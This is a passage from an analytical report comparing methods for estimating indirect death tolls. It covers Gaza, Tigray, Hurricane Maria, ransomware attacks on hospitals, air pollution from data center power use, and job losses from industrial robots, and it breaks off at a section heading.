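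Researchers can also estimate indirect deaths one disease at a time. Abukmail, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime*, covered heart disease, stroke, three cancers, type 1 diabetes and kidney disease that requires dialysis. For most of these they simulated the patients Gaza would normally have had, assumed what share still received treatment, and applied survival rates for treated and untreated patients from earlier studies. They estimated 1,489 excess deaths up to early February 2024, after subtracting the deaths expected without the war. For the next six months they projected 1,680 more with a ceasefire, 2,480 if the war continued as it was and 2,680 if it escalated.

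Without a ceasefire, that makes about 4,000 excess deaths in ten months, or 6,000 over fifteen months at the same pace. The model leaves out infections, newborn deaths, type 2 diabetes and chronic lung disease, so a total of 8,500 from all causes is plausible. The check is loose because the result depends on the assumed share of patients who were treated. Still, the estimates from the disease model and the survey are much closer to each other than either is to the one from the four-to-one multiplier.

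### Tigray: 518,000 or 102,000

The war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, lasted from November 2020 to November 2022, and journalists and researchers had little access to it. Researchers at Ghent University combined separate projections for violence, starvation and lack of medical care, and estimated 518,000 civilian deaths (range 311,000 to 808,000). McGowan, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, asked Tigrayans living abroad about their relatives and estimated 102,466 excess deaths among people aged 15 and over.

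Their online survey collected usable answers from 791 people, who reported on 10,725 relatives, 310 of whom had died in Tigray since the war began. Respondents attributed 224 of the deaths to intentional or war-related injury and 64 to starvation or disease. Even if the war caused all 86 deaths not attributed to such injuries, that is about two indirect deaths for every five violent ones. However, respondents knew the survey was about the conflict, so they may have left out some deaths from illness.

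The survey's total leaves out children, so the two totals don't cover the same people. If two-fifths of Tigray's 5.7 million people were under 15, roughly as in Ethiopia as a whole, about 18 percent of those children would have had to die to account for the difference between the totals. McGowan and colleagues cite a household survey that put deaths before age five at 59 per 1,000 births, about double the pre-war rate. That survey left out the worst-hit areas, but its figure is far below 18 percent.

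The diaspora survey suggests a smaller toll but is too weak to give a precise one, with an interval from 17,455 to 159,382. Few respondents passed the survey on, so the team had recruited nearly nine in ten of them directly, and their families were richer and more urban than most. Their answers implied an adult death rate of 1.0 per 1,000 per year before the war, compared with 5.2 in another estimate, so they had probably forgotten or never heard of many deaths. McGowan and colleagues used projected rates for Ethiopia as their baseline instead. If respondents also missed wartime deaths, the estimated toll is too low. The survey also recorded too few child deaths to estimate how many children died. Even so, the top of its interval is about half the bottom of Ghent's range, and 518,000 is probably much too high.

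Counts based on reports were far lower than either estimate. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, which collects reports from news media, local partners and social media, recorded 5,325 deaths from fighting and attacks on civilians in Tigray, about one-twentieth of the diaspora estimate. Most killings never reached its sources because journalists were shut out and phone and internet links were often cut.

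## Hurricane Maria, 2017: deaths in the months after services failed

Puerto Rico, a US territory, registers nearly every death, so the dispute after Hurricane Maria was over how many deaths the hurricane had caused, not how many people had died. The hurricane struck on September 20, 2017, and in December the government put the toll at 64. It kept that figure until August 2018, when it accepted an estimate of 2,975.

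Most of the deaths missing from the official toll came after the storm had passed. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey, led from Harvard University, in which the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone service by the end of the year. About 14 percent of households had been unable to get medicines, and nearly 10 percent had trouble using breathing equipment that needed electricity.

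### What the death certificates recorded

The official toll of 64 included only people whose death certificates linked the death to the hurricane, according to *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, a 2018 letter in the journal *JAMA* by Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard. If a patient died after a power cut stopped their dialysis, a doctor could correctly write "kidney failure" without mentioning the power cut. US guidance does allow doctors to attribute a death to a storm that cut off necessary medical care, so 64 was too low even by the official rules. Puerto Rico also required its forensic institute to confirm every hurricane death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to the town.

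George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018), an independent study commissioned by the governor, included interviews with 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths. Most doctors had no formal training in filling out death certificates. Some found the guidelines for disasters confusing, and others thought that attributing a death to the hurricane was too subjective or might expose them to lawsuits. Puerto Rico has since made such training compulsory for doctors, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*.

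Death registration was disrupted much less. It took 17 days on average instead of 12, and fewer than 1 percent of certificates gave a medically implausible cause. The registry could therefore show which diseases people had died of.

Lugo and Rivera (2023), in *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria*, estimated excess deaths separately for each cause. By the end of March 2018, heart disease alone accounted for about 590 excess deaths (interval 284 to 916), nine times the official toll for all causes. Deaths from diabetes, sepsis and kidney failure also rose, and Lugo and Rivera point out that dialysis centers had lost power and had generators that were not designed for long use. They found no clear rise in deaths from cancer, falls or traffic accidents. One would expect this pattern if interrupted care was killing people, since a few months without a clinic matter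 more to a dialysis patient than to most people with cancer.

### Thirty-eight deaths

The government stopped sharing mortality data with the public in December 2017 and refused the Harvard team's request for it, so the team asked households instead. In January and February 2018, interviewers surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members. Families reported 18 deaths in 2017 before the hurricane and 38 in the 102 days between the hurricane and the end of the year. The annual death rate after the hurricane was therefore:

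38 / ((9,522 − 18) × 102/365) ≈ 14.3 per 1,000

The official rate for the same weeks of 2016 was about 8.8 per 1,000, which would have meant about 23 deaths in the sample. The whole estimate therefore rests on about 15 extra deaths. The published toll corresponds to a population of 3.03 million, the survey's own estimate, so each person in the sample represented about 318 people on the island:

14.6 × 318 ≈ 4,640

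The published figure is 4,645. With the official 2016 population of 3.4 million, the same rates would have given about 5,200.

The small number of deaths also explains the wide interval. A count of independent deaths varies by chance by roughly its square root, which is about 6 for a count of 38. A 95 percent interval extends about twice that far each way, from about 26 to 50 deaths. Subtracting the expected 23 leaves between 3 and 27 extra deaths, and multiplying by 318 gives a toll of roughly 800 to 8,500. The published interval is 793 to 8,498. Subtracting the expected deaths removes most of the count but none of the chance variation, so the uncertainty is much larger relative to the excess than to the death rate. Halving the width of the interval would have required surveying about 13,000 households.

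Kishore and colleagues thought 4,645 was probably too low because nobody was left to report the death of a person who had lived alone. Adjusting for this raised the estimate to 5,740. But the surveyed families reported only 18 deaths between January and the hurricane, when about 55 would be expected at 8 deaths per 1,000 a year, the rate the team had used to plan the sample. Some families may have forgotten older deaths, or dated them after the hurricane because it was the event everyone remembered. Misdating would inflate the toll, and ten misdated deaths would have added about 3,200 to it. In a letter that Latino Rebels quotes, Santos-Lozada and Howard similarly argued that the survey underestimated deaths before the storm and overestimated them afterwards.

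The survey implies that about 12,100 people died in the 102 days. The registry recorded 11,375 deaths from September to December, of which roughly 1,500 would have come before the storm, leaving about 9,900. In a sample of this size, that corresponds to about 30 deaths instead of the 38 the survey found. A difference of eight deaths is well within chance, so the survey was not necessarily badly done, but its central estimate of excess deaths was about twice what the registry supports.

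### Fitting expected deaths to the registry

Researchers at George Washington University had the registry data, so they could replace the sample with a full count. The uncertain part was how many deaths to expect without the hurricane. They could estimate this baseline from Puerto Rico's own records, whereas researchers studying the Congo had to borrow one from other places.

They began with monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017, divided by age, sex and the level of development of the municipality. They then fitted a regression model, which in outline has this form:

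log(expected deaths) = log(population) + group + month + trend

The group term reflects the fact that old people die at higher rates than young ones. The month term captures the seasons, and the trend captures the slow fall in Puerto Rico's death rates during those years. Fitting the model means choosing values for these terms that reproduce the 86 months of past deaths as closely as possible. The researchers then extended the model to September 2017 through February 2018, entered the population they thought was on the island, and added up the results. The model predicted 13,633 deaths and the registry recorded 16,608:

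16,608 − 13,633 = 2,975

The 95 percent interval, 2,658 to 3,290, is far narrower than the survey's, mainly because nobody had to scale up from a sample.

### Why other registry estimates were lower

Santos-Lozada and Howard used the same registry and found 1,139 excess deaths from September 20 to the end of December. The table shows how much estimates vary with the period they cover and how they account for migration.

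| Estimate | Period | Allows for people leaving? | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | September 20 to December | No | 1,139 |
| George Washington University | September to October | Yes | 1,271 |
| George Washington University | September to December | Yes | 2,098 |
| George Washington University | September to February | Yes | 2,975 |
| George Washington University, census population | September to February | No | 1,191 |
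| Kishore and colleagues | September 20 to December | Partly | 4,645 |

George Washington University's estimate more than doubled when the university extended the period from two months to six. By contrast, Santos-Lozada and Howard found 459 excess deaths in September, 564 in October and only 116 in November. KFF Health News' *After The Hurricane, Enduring Pain* reports that deaths were back to normal by December.

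The disagreement about December comes largely from migration. By mid-February 2018 the island had about 8 percent fewer people than in mid-September, and an ordinary number of deaths for 3.3 million people is too many for 3.05 million. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the George Washington study, gives an excess of 1,191 deaths, with an interval from 836 to 1,544, if nobody left because of the storm, and 2,975 if departures are estimated from airline data. The intervals for the two estimates do not overlap, so neither can include the uncertainty about how many people left.

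The adjustment for migration may be too large. It cut expected deaths from about 15,400 to 13,600, or nearly 12 percent, although the population gradually fell by only 8 percent. A cut that large would make sense if older people had been especially likely to leave, but in the Harvard survey the people who left had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. If expected deaths had fallen by 8 percent throughout, the excess would be about 2,400. Lugo and Rivera also adjusted for migration, and their monthly estimates of excess deaths from all causes add up to roughly 2,000 by the end of February.

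Santos-Lozada and Howard's estimate of 1,139 deaths is also low, apparently because it counts only deaths above the top of the predicted range. In *JAMA Reply*, Santos-Lozada recalculated the toll as 1,011 by subtracting the top of that range, 10,448 deaths, from the 11,459 that occurred. The reply attributes the difference from 1,139 to updated death counts, which suggests that the original estimate used the same subtraction. The result is a cautious minimum rather than a best estimate, because it includes only deaths that ordinary variation can hardly explain.

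Deaths in Puerto Rico rise every winter, so a model without a month term would count some of that rise as hurricane deaths. A baseline only 5 percent too low would add about 700 deaths over the six months. A month term accounts only for an average winter, so extra deaths from a bad flu season would still be included in the toll. Lugo and Rivera found about 110 excess deaths from pneumonia and influenza between November and January and warned that the hurricane did not necessarily cause them. Comparing the same months of two years is a simpler way to account for the season. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* does this and finds 1,650 more deaths from mid-September to March than a year earlier, but the comparison ignores migration and is reliable only if the previous winter was normal.

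Six months may still be too short to capture all the deaths. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (2024) estimates that an average storm raises a state's death rate for about 14 years and causes 37 excess deaths per 100,000 people over that time. Less than 1 percent of those deaths come in the month of landfall. The effect did not appear when the researchers assigned storms to states or dates at random. But over such a long period even a small error in the baseline adds up, and the causes of late deaths are hard to trace.

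The best-supported estimate of Maria's death toll in the six months after the storm is 2,000 to 3,000. Death registration removed most of the doubt about the total number of deaths, and the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from not knowing who was still on the island.

### A baseline that followed a false dip

A fitted baseline can be wrong even where deaths are well registered. In May 2022 WHO published an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany during the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) explains why this was too high. WHO had scaled up Germany's deaths for 2016–2018 because a check suggested that registration was incomplete, but it had not done the same for 2019, so deaths seemed to drop that year. The model's spline, a flexible curve fitted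 to the data, followed the false drop and continued downward into 2020 and 2021, which made the expected deaths too low.

The team went back to the unadjusted deaths, replaced the curve with a straight trend, and got 122,000 excess deaths, 37 percent fewer than before, with an interval from 101,000 to 143,000. The first interval had started at 161,000, above the top of the corrected one, because it treated the adjusted data as correct. Jon Wakefield, the statistician who led the modeling, told the University of Washington, "Almost straight away, we realized there was a problem". Researchers could see that the result was implausible because Germany had good records. With the unadjusted data, the curve and the straight line gave similar answers, so the faulty adjustment caused most of the error.

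### Ransomware attacks on hospitals

Maria cut off care across all of Puerto Rico at once, leaving no unaffected part of the island for comparison. Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's computers until the organization pays, cuts off services at one hospital or chain while others nearby keep working. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) uses this difference to estimate how many more patients die when a hospital's systems go down.

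The study used hospital identification numbers to link two kinds of records. The first was a database of attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021, which the researchers had built from breach reports to the government, a commercial monitoring service and news coverage. It listed 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals, with the date each was discovered. The second was claims data from Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65, which show when each patient entered and left the hospital and whether the patient died there. Answering the question required both sources because deaths appear only in the claims and attacks only in the database.

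Attacked hospitals send ambulances elsewhere, so they treat different patients after an attack than before it, and comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The researchers concentrated on people who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted. They compared these patients with others admitted in the previous five weeks who had gone home or died before the attack.

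Such a comparison has its own bias, since the sickest patients stay longest and are more likely to be in the hospital on any given day. Neprash and colleagues measured that bias at similar hospitals in the same state but in a different hospital market. There, patients still in the hospital on the date of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die than those whose stays had already ended. At attacked hospitals, the gap was 1.2 points wider. After further adjusting for age, illness and type of treatment, they estimated the increase at 1.27 points on an average death rate of 3.74 percent, a 34 percent rise. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked later, gave a 38 percent rise.

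Several checks support a real effect. Hospital characteristics did not predict when attackers would strike, and patients already in neighboring hospitals did not die more often. In the working paper that preceded the article, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found larger increases, of 36 to 55 percent, for attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The margin of error on the 1.27-point estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate only slightly, to 1.15, but makes it statistically weak. The working paper's main estimate was 0.77 points, or 21 percent, so the result also changed considerably between versions.

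The working paper also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Some patients may have died in the hospital who would otherwise have died soon after going home, in which case the attacks changed where or when people died more than how many did. The extra deaths may also have been too few to detect among all deaths in that period. The percentages describe deaths in the hospital and do not convert directly into a number of lives lost.

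The study covers only older and disabled patients in traditional Medicare and would miss anyone harmed months later by a postponed scan. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that Neprash's group has received $2.4 million from the National Institutes of Health to study the long-term effects on rural hospitals and hospitals that mainly serve poor patients.

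## Data centers and air pollution: deaths estimated by models

Researchers use chains of models to estimate how many people are killed by pollution from the power stations that supply data centers. They can't compare exposed people with unexposed people, because wind carries the pollution across much of the United States. With ransomware, they can compare patients at different hospitals, because attacks shut down some hospitals and not others.

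*Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Environmental Research Letters*, November 2026) estimates that the electricity data centers took from the US grid in 2023 caused 650 premature deaths. Fine particles account for 513 of these (interval 469 to 557) and ozone, the main component of smog, for 137 (90 to 183). Earlier, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpaid Toll*, projected about 1,300 deaths a year by the end of the decade, and Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, put the damage at about $25 billion a year. The three estimates differ mostly because they counted different things.

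### From electricity demand to deaths

The first step is to simulate the power grid. *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality* (MIT Climate Portal) describes a model that calculates how much electricity each of more than 10,000 US generators produces every hour and how power flows between regions. The team assumed that data centers draw power around the clock and, according to *It Turns Out AI Data Centers Are Killing Hundreds of People* (Wilkins, 2026), compared the real grid with a hypothetical one without data centers.

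The comparison shows which power plants run more because of data centers. Grid operators generally use the cheapest power first, so wind farms and nuclear plants produce about the same amount with or without data centers. Most of the extra electricity comes from plants that burn gas or coal, which may be far from the data center. A data center in northern Virginia can cause an old coal plant in the Ohio Valley to burn more fuel. The model estimates the extra nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide that each generator emits.

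A second model, GEOS-Chem, then simulates how these gases travel and react in the atmosphere. Some of them combine with ammonia, which comes mostly from farms, to form fine particles. The same emissions therefore produce more particles in the Midwest, where ammonia is plentiful. Data centers also raised ozone levels in summer, when nitrogen oxides help form ozone, and lowered them in winter, when nitrogen oxides destroy it. Chen and colleagues found that data centers added 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter to the yearly average, and up to about 0.2 in the worst places. The US legal limit for the yearly average is 9 micrograms per cubic meter.

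In the last steps, the team applied exposure-response functions and multiplied by population and current death rates, as in the attributable-deaths formula. A rough version shows that the result is the right size. About 3.09 million people died in the United States in 2023. With the relative risk from the study of Türkiye, 1.08 for every 10 micrograms, an extra 0.02 micrograms for everyone gives:

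3,090,000 × (1 − 1/1.08^(0.02/10)) ≈ 480

An extra 0.08 micrograms would give an estimate of about 1,900 deaths. If the team used a similar function, the published estimate of 513 deaths corresponds to an average increase of just over 0.02 micrograms per person.

Virginia and Texas have the most data center demand, but their estimated death rates from the resulting air pollution are only about half those of most Midwestern states. Iowa, Kansas and South Dakota have some of the highest rates. *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the largest numbers of deaths were in densely populated parts of the Northeast, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest.

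### What the intervals leave out

The interval for fine particles extends only 9 percent either way. An interval this narrow can hardly cover more than the statistical error in the exposure-response function, and it leaves out the choice of function. Muller's estimate of the damage from air pollution rises from $4.6 billion to $10.7 billion with a steeper function. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates 4.4 deaths a year for one site in Mississippi with one function and 8.5 with another, which comes from a more recent group of US adults. Halving or doubling the MIT estimate for particles would give about 250 or about 1,000 deaths.

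Han and colleagues used COBRA, a screening tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that gives a low and a high estimate from different functions. They estimate 189 deaths for grid electricity in 2019, with a low of 138 and a high of 240. That range is wider than the MIT interval, but it measures the difference between the functions' estimates, which the MIT interval does not.

How much electricity data centers use is also uncertain. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) estimates that they used between 3.8 and 5.7 percent of US electricity in 2023, depending on how close to full capacity they ran. The MIT team assumed 3.8 percent. At 5.7 percent, its estimated death toll would be about 50 percent higher.

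Nobody has observed whether an increase as small as 0.02 micrograms kills anyone, because epidemiologists compare people whose exposure differs by several micrograms. But the increase adds to the pollution that Americans already breathe, so the calculation depends only on how quickly deaths rise with exposure at ordinary US levels, which large studies have measured. The estimate would be much too high if particles were harmless below some threshold and most Americans lived below it. Han and colleagues note that fine particles have no known safe level.

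### Marginal and average shares

There are two ways to assign a power station's pollution to its customers. An average calculation gives each customer a share in proportion to the electricity it uses. A marginal calculation assigns a customer the pollution that would disappear if that customer stopped using electricity.

Suppose a region gets 60 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year from nuclear and wind and 40 from coal, and each TWh of coal power kills 10 people. Data centers use 10 of the 100 TWh. An average calculation attributes a tenth of the 400 deaths to them, which is 40. Without data centers, however, the nuclear and wind plants would run as before and the coal plants would produce 10 TWh less, so a marginal calculation attributes 100 deaths to them.

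The marginal figure matches the definition of excess deaths, but marginal figures for different users can add up to more than the total, as can deaths attributed to separate causes. If ten industries each used 10 TWh, calculating each one separately would give 100 deaths per industry and 1,000 in all, although coal kills only 400 people. Average shares always add up to the total, so they are better for dividing responsibility among everyone who uses the grid.

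The MIT team made a marginal calculation. Edwards reports that data centers used 3.8 percent of US generation but accounted for 5.3 percent of deaths from electricity. These percentages imply that US electricity caused about 12,300 deaths in 2023:

650 / 0.053 ≈ 12,300

An average share of 3.8 percent would be about 470 deaths. The marginal method's estimate is about 40 percent higher, although part of the difference may come from the regions where data centers are concentrated.

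The implied total is plausible. Han and colleagues cite a study that attributed 460,000 deaths to particles from US coal plants between 1999 and 2020, an average of about 21,000 a year. Coal burning fell sharply over that period.

The marginal result applies to the power stations that existed in 2023. Over a decade, demand also affects which plants utilities build and close. Virginia Electric and Power Company plans to keep 2,099 megawatts of coal capacity until 2039 and to add 5,934 megawatts of gas to meet demand from AI data centers. Plans like these could raise long-run deaths per TWh above the 2023 figure, while new wind and solar farms would lower them.

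### Why the other estimates differ

| Estimate | Year | Share of US electricity | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | 3.8% | Marginal, full chemistry model | 650 |
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 4.4% | Average, simplified air model | 433 |
| Han and colleagues | 2028 | up to 12% | Average, simplified air model | 1,300 |
| Muller | 2025 | 5–6% | Average, simplified air model | about 460 |

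Han and colleagues first forecast the 1,300 deaths for 2030 in *The Unpaid Toll*, then moved the forecast to 2028 in an October 2025 revision. The number depends mostly on how fast data centers grow. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite a forecast that data centers will use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The upper end is 3.3 times the 2023 figure, and 1,300 is three times the 433 deaths that Han and colleagues estimate for 2023, so their projection evidently assumes high growth. If 580 TWh would cause 1,300 deaths, 325 TWh would cause about 730 at the same rate.

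Forecasts for 2030 differ even more. In one, US data centers consume 606 TWh, while building everything companies have announced would require 2,086 TWh. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues treat the second figure as an outer bound, because companies will not build everything they announce. They attribute 97 percent of the expected growth in pollution between 2024 and 2030 to increased electricity use and only 3 percent to changes in where data centers are.

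The 1,300 figure is now cited without the growth assumption behind it. Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge* reports a warning from a group of more than 800 former EPA employees, who cite the figure and add that recent rollbacks of pollution rules could increase the number of deaths.

Greenhouse gases account for $20.0 billion of Muller's $24.6 billion in damage, and local air pollution accounts for $4.59 billion. Muller values a death at $10 million, so the air pollution figure represents about 460 deaths. Dividing the whole $24.6 billion by $10 million would give about 2,460, more than five times too many. Climate damage falls on people all over the world for many decades, and its dollar value is disputed. At $50 per ton of carbon dioxide instead of $190, the total drops to $9.9 billion.

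Dollar figures are also hard to compare. Han and colleagues put the health cost for 2023 at $6.7 billion, almost 50% more than Muller's estimate of air pollution damage, although they estimate slightly fewer deaths. They include costs such as asthma and lost workdays, which Muller leaves out to avoid counting the same illness twice.

The figures 433 and 460 are close partly by coincidence. Muller's estimate covers 251 TWh of electricity, over 40 percent more than data centers used in 2023, and leaves out deaths from ozone. At Muller's rate per TWh, the 2023 toll would be about 320. Han and colleagues give 401 for grid electricity alone, and the MIT result comes to about 470 when calculated as an average share. The three estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5 once they cover the same year and use the same kind of attribution. Muller's formula gives an average rate because it divides a region's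 emissions by all of the region's generation, including nuclear and wind, although Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite the paper as an example of marginal accounting.

The use of simpler air models probably explains little of the remaining difference between the estimates. COBRA's air model agrees closely with full chemistry models for power plants, with a correlation of 0.92. In the Mississippi study, two simplified models gave 5.4 and 6.0 deaths for the same emissions released at ground level. The exposure-response function matters more, and a steeper one would raise Muller's figure to about 1,070 deaths.

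These studies suggest that data centers' grid electricity caused several hundred deaths in 2023. A range of about 300 to 1,300 allows for the choice of function and attribution method, and 650 is a reasonable central estimate for a marginal calculation.

### How much of this is AI

Besides running AI, data centers store files, stream films, run company software and mine cryptocurrency. The estimate of 650 deaths covers all data centers in 2023, when AI was a small part of their work, although the headline of Wilkins's article attributes hundreds of deaths a year to AI data centers. Muller cites an International Energy Agency estimate that AI uses roughly 15 percent of data centers' energy. Cryptocurrency mining used about 20 percent of the electricity in Muller's own data.

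If AI accounts for 15 percent of the 650 deaths attributed to data centers, its share is about 100. That is probably too high for 2023, since AI's share has been growing. The estimate also assumes that AI's power use causes deaths at the average rate for data centers. Calculating AI's marginal effect would require running the grid model with only AI's demand removed, and the result would depend on where and when AI companies use power.

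Han and colleagues cite a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that AI will become the main use of data centers by 2028. If AI used half of their electricity that year, its share of the projected 1,300 deaths would be about 650. Nobody has published a separate measurement of AI's electricity use to refine this estimate, because companies run AI and other software in the same buildings.

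### Generators at the data center

The MIT study covers only power from the grid, but data centers also burn fuel on site. Nearly all have backup diesel generators, which operators must test regularly. Han and colleagues attribute 32 of the 433 deaths they estimate for 2023 to these generators. Adding those 32 deaths to the MIT estimate would raise it to about 680.

The estimated number of deaths depends on how often the backup generators run. In 2023, Virginia's generators emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed. Han and colleagues estimate that emissions at 10 percent of the permitted level would cause 13 to 19 deaths a year from the state's generators alone. Emissions at the full permitted level would cause about ten times as many. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University project hundreds of deaths a year nationwide if data centers used their backup diesel generators for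 more than emergencies, according to the Laconia Daily Sun.

Some data center developers now install gas turbines as their main source of power because a grid connection can take years. Qiang and colleagues studied the turbines that supply Colossus 2, an AI data center that SpaceXAI runs near the Mississippi-Tennessee border. The fleet had grown to about 1.5 gigawatts by May 2026. Mississippi treats the turbines as temporary, so they need no power plant permit, and their hourly emissions are not publicly reported.

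The researchers checked the pollution by comparing satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from April to July 2026 with readings at the same hours on the same days in the two previous years. Relative to a similar area farther out, levels within 5 kilometers of the turbines had risen by about half of the earlier average. Among 656 US urban locations, no other showed such an unusual rise. The rise grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power stations could not explain it, because they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

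The team estimated deaths through the same kind of sequence of calculations as the MIT study. They calculated emissions of 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from the turbine models and their operating times. Gas deliveries to the site implied 181 to 309 kilograms, a range that includes the estimate but is too wide to confirm it precisely. The team then used an air model to convert the emissions into particles and estimated 4.4 deaths a year, 82 percent of them outside Mississippi and half of them more than about 150 kilometers from the site. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out ozone, the particles that the turbines emit directly and any harm from nitrogen dioxide itself.

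Almost all of the deaths come from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Those turbines produced 78 percent of the fleet's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides.

Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers* gives a similar estimate, 3.4 to 6.5 deaths a year, for a data center with its own gas turbines in Loudoun County, Virginia. These tolls are small, but there may soon be many such sites. As of mid-2026, developers had plans for 189 gigawatts of gas power to serve data centers directly. If all of it caused as many deaths per gigawatt as the Mississippi fleet, the toll would be about 550 a year. Much of this capacity will probably never be built, and some of the plants will be cleaner than the Mississippi fleet, but on-site power could still add substantially to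 the deaths from grid electricity.

### Too few deaths to find in a registry

The United States registers nearly every death, yet its records can neither confirm nor refute the 650. The share of all deaths in 2023 is:

650 / 3,090,000 ≈ 0.021 percent

The estimated toll equals about one in 4,750 US deaths, or fewer than the country records in two hours. Chance alone would move a yearly count of 3.09 million by about 3,400 either way, five times the toll. Even if demographers knew the baseline exactly, they would need about 28 years of US data, some 87 million deaths, to distinguish a yearly excess of this size from chance.

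The baseline is uncertain. About 190,000 fewer people died in 2023 than in 2022, mainly because Covid-19 killed fewer people. An error of 0.1% in the baseline would shift the estimated excess by about 3,100 deaths. The 650 deaths are attributable deaths, and the figure is a gross toll. Some press reports call them excess deaths, but nobody observed an excess.

Looking only at the worst-affected states would not make these deaths much easier to detect. The national toll is about 2 deaths per million people a year. If Iowa's rate were three times as high, the state would have about 19 extra deaths a year. More than 30,000 people die there annually, and chance would move that number by about 340 either way. Researchers also could not easily find a comparison state, since neighboring states share much of the same air and grid.

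Finding no effect in death records would therefore be no evidence for or against the estimate of 650 deaths. The estimate's accuracy depends on every step used to calculate it, and researchers can test some of those steps separately. Large power stations report hourly emissions to the EPA, which researchers can use to check the grid model. They can check the air models against ground monitors and satellites, though a model that predicts total pollution well could still be wrong about an added 0.02 micrograms. The exposure-response function is the hardest step to check and has the largest effect on the estimated toll. Better evidence on it would have to come from studies of much larger changes in pollution than data centers cause, such as the drop after a coal plant closes.

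## Industrial robots and working-age deaths: evidence on lost work

Deaths caused by lost work are easier to detect in death records than deaths caused by data center pollution, because job losses fall heavily on particular people and towns, while pollution spreads a tiny risk over nearly everyone. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) used death records to measure how the spread of industrial robots between 1993 and 2007 affected deaths among working-age Americans. These robots did factory work such as welding and lifting, so the results concern an older kind of automation, not today's AI.

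### Places with more and fewer robots

The study compared local labor markets called commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. Its robot data came from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated the robots in each zone from its mix of industries. If car makers nationwide added 10 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry added any, a zone where car makers employ a fifth of all workers would be assigned 2 new robots per 1,000 workers, and a zone where they employ a twentieth would be assigned 0.5. *Opioid Crisis and Labor Markets* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the actual average increase was 2.03 robots per 1,000 workers and the median was 1.53.

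A simple comparison of these zones could mislead, because companies may buy robots where workers are scarce, expensive or in poor health, and those conditions could affect deaths directly. The researchers therefore used robot adoption by the same industries in Europe to predict adoption in the United States. European factories were not responding to Americans' health, so where American adoption rose in step with Europe's, the cause was probably better and cheaper machines. The method fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents, such as a worldwide slump in demand for cars.

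Industrial robots reduced employment. *You have been terminated* cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. O'Brien estimates that the country lost 400,000 to 750,000 jobs, in services as well as manufacturing.

### Deaths in middle age

O'Brien and colleagues found that all-cause death rates rose among men and women aged 45 to 54 where robots spread faster. They also found more deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, though the pattern differed by age and sex. The 45 to 54 age group is close to the one that lost the most work, since *Demographics and Automation* finds that robots mainly replace workers aged 36 to 55.

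An earlier working paper, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, estimated that robots could account for 12 percent of the rise in overdose mortality between 1993 and 2007. Yearly US overdose deaths rose by roughly 20,000 over that period, so 12 percent would be about 2,400 deaths a year by 2007. The effects were largest among men aged 30 to 54 in manufacturing counties.

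O'Brien also reports that robots raised deaths from overdoses and suicide more in states with less generous Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Generous unemployment insurance reduced the effect on suicide. This pattern suggests that lost income and lost care caused some of the harm, though states with generous programs differ in other ways too.

A second natural experiment, *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019), compared counties where a car assembly plant closed with counties where plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, there were 8.6 more opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people than expected, an increase of 85 percent. This is good evidence that losing factory work can kill, but it isn't independent confirmation of the robot study, because much the same team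 did both and plants close for many reasons besides automation.

### Long-serving workers who lost their jobs

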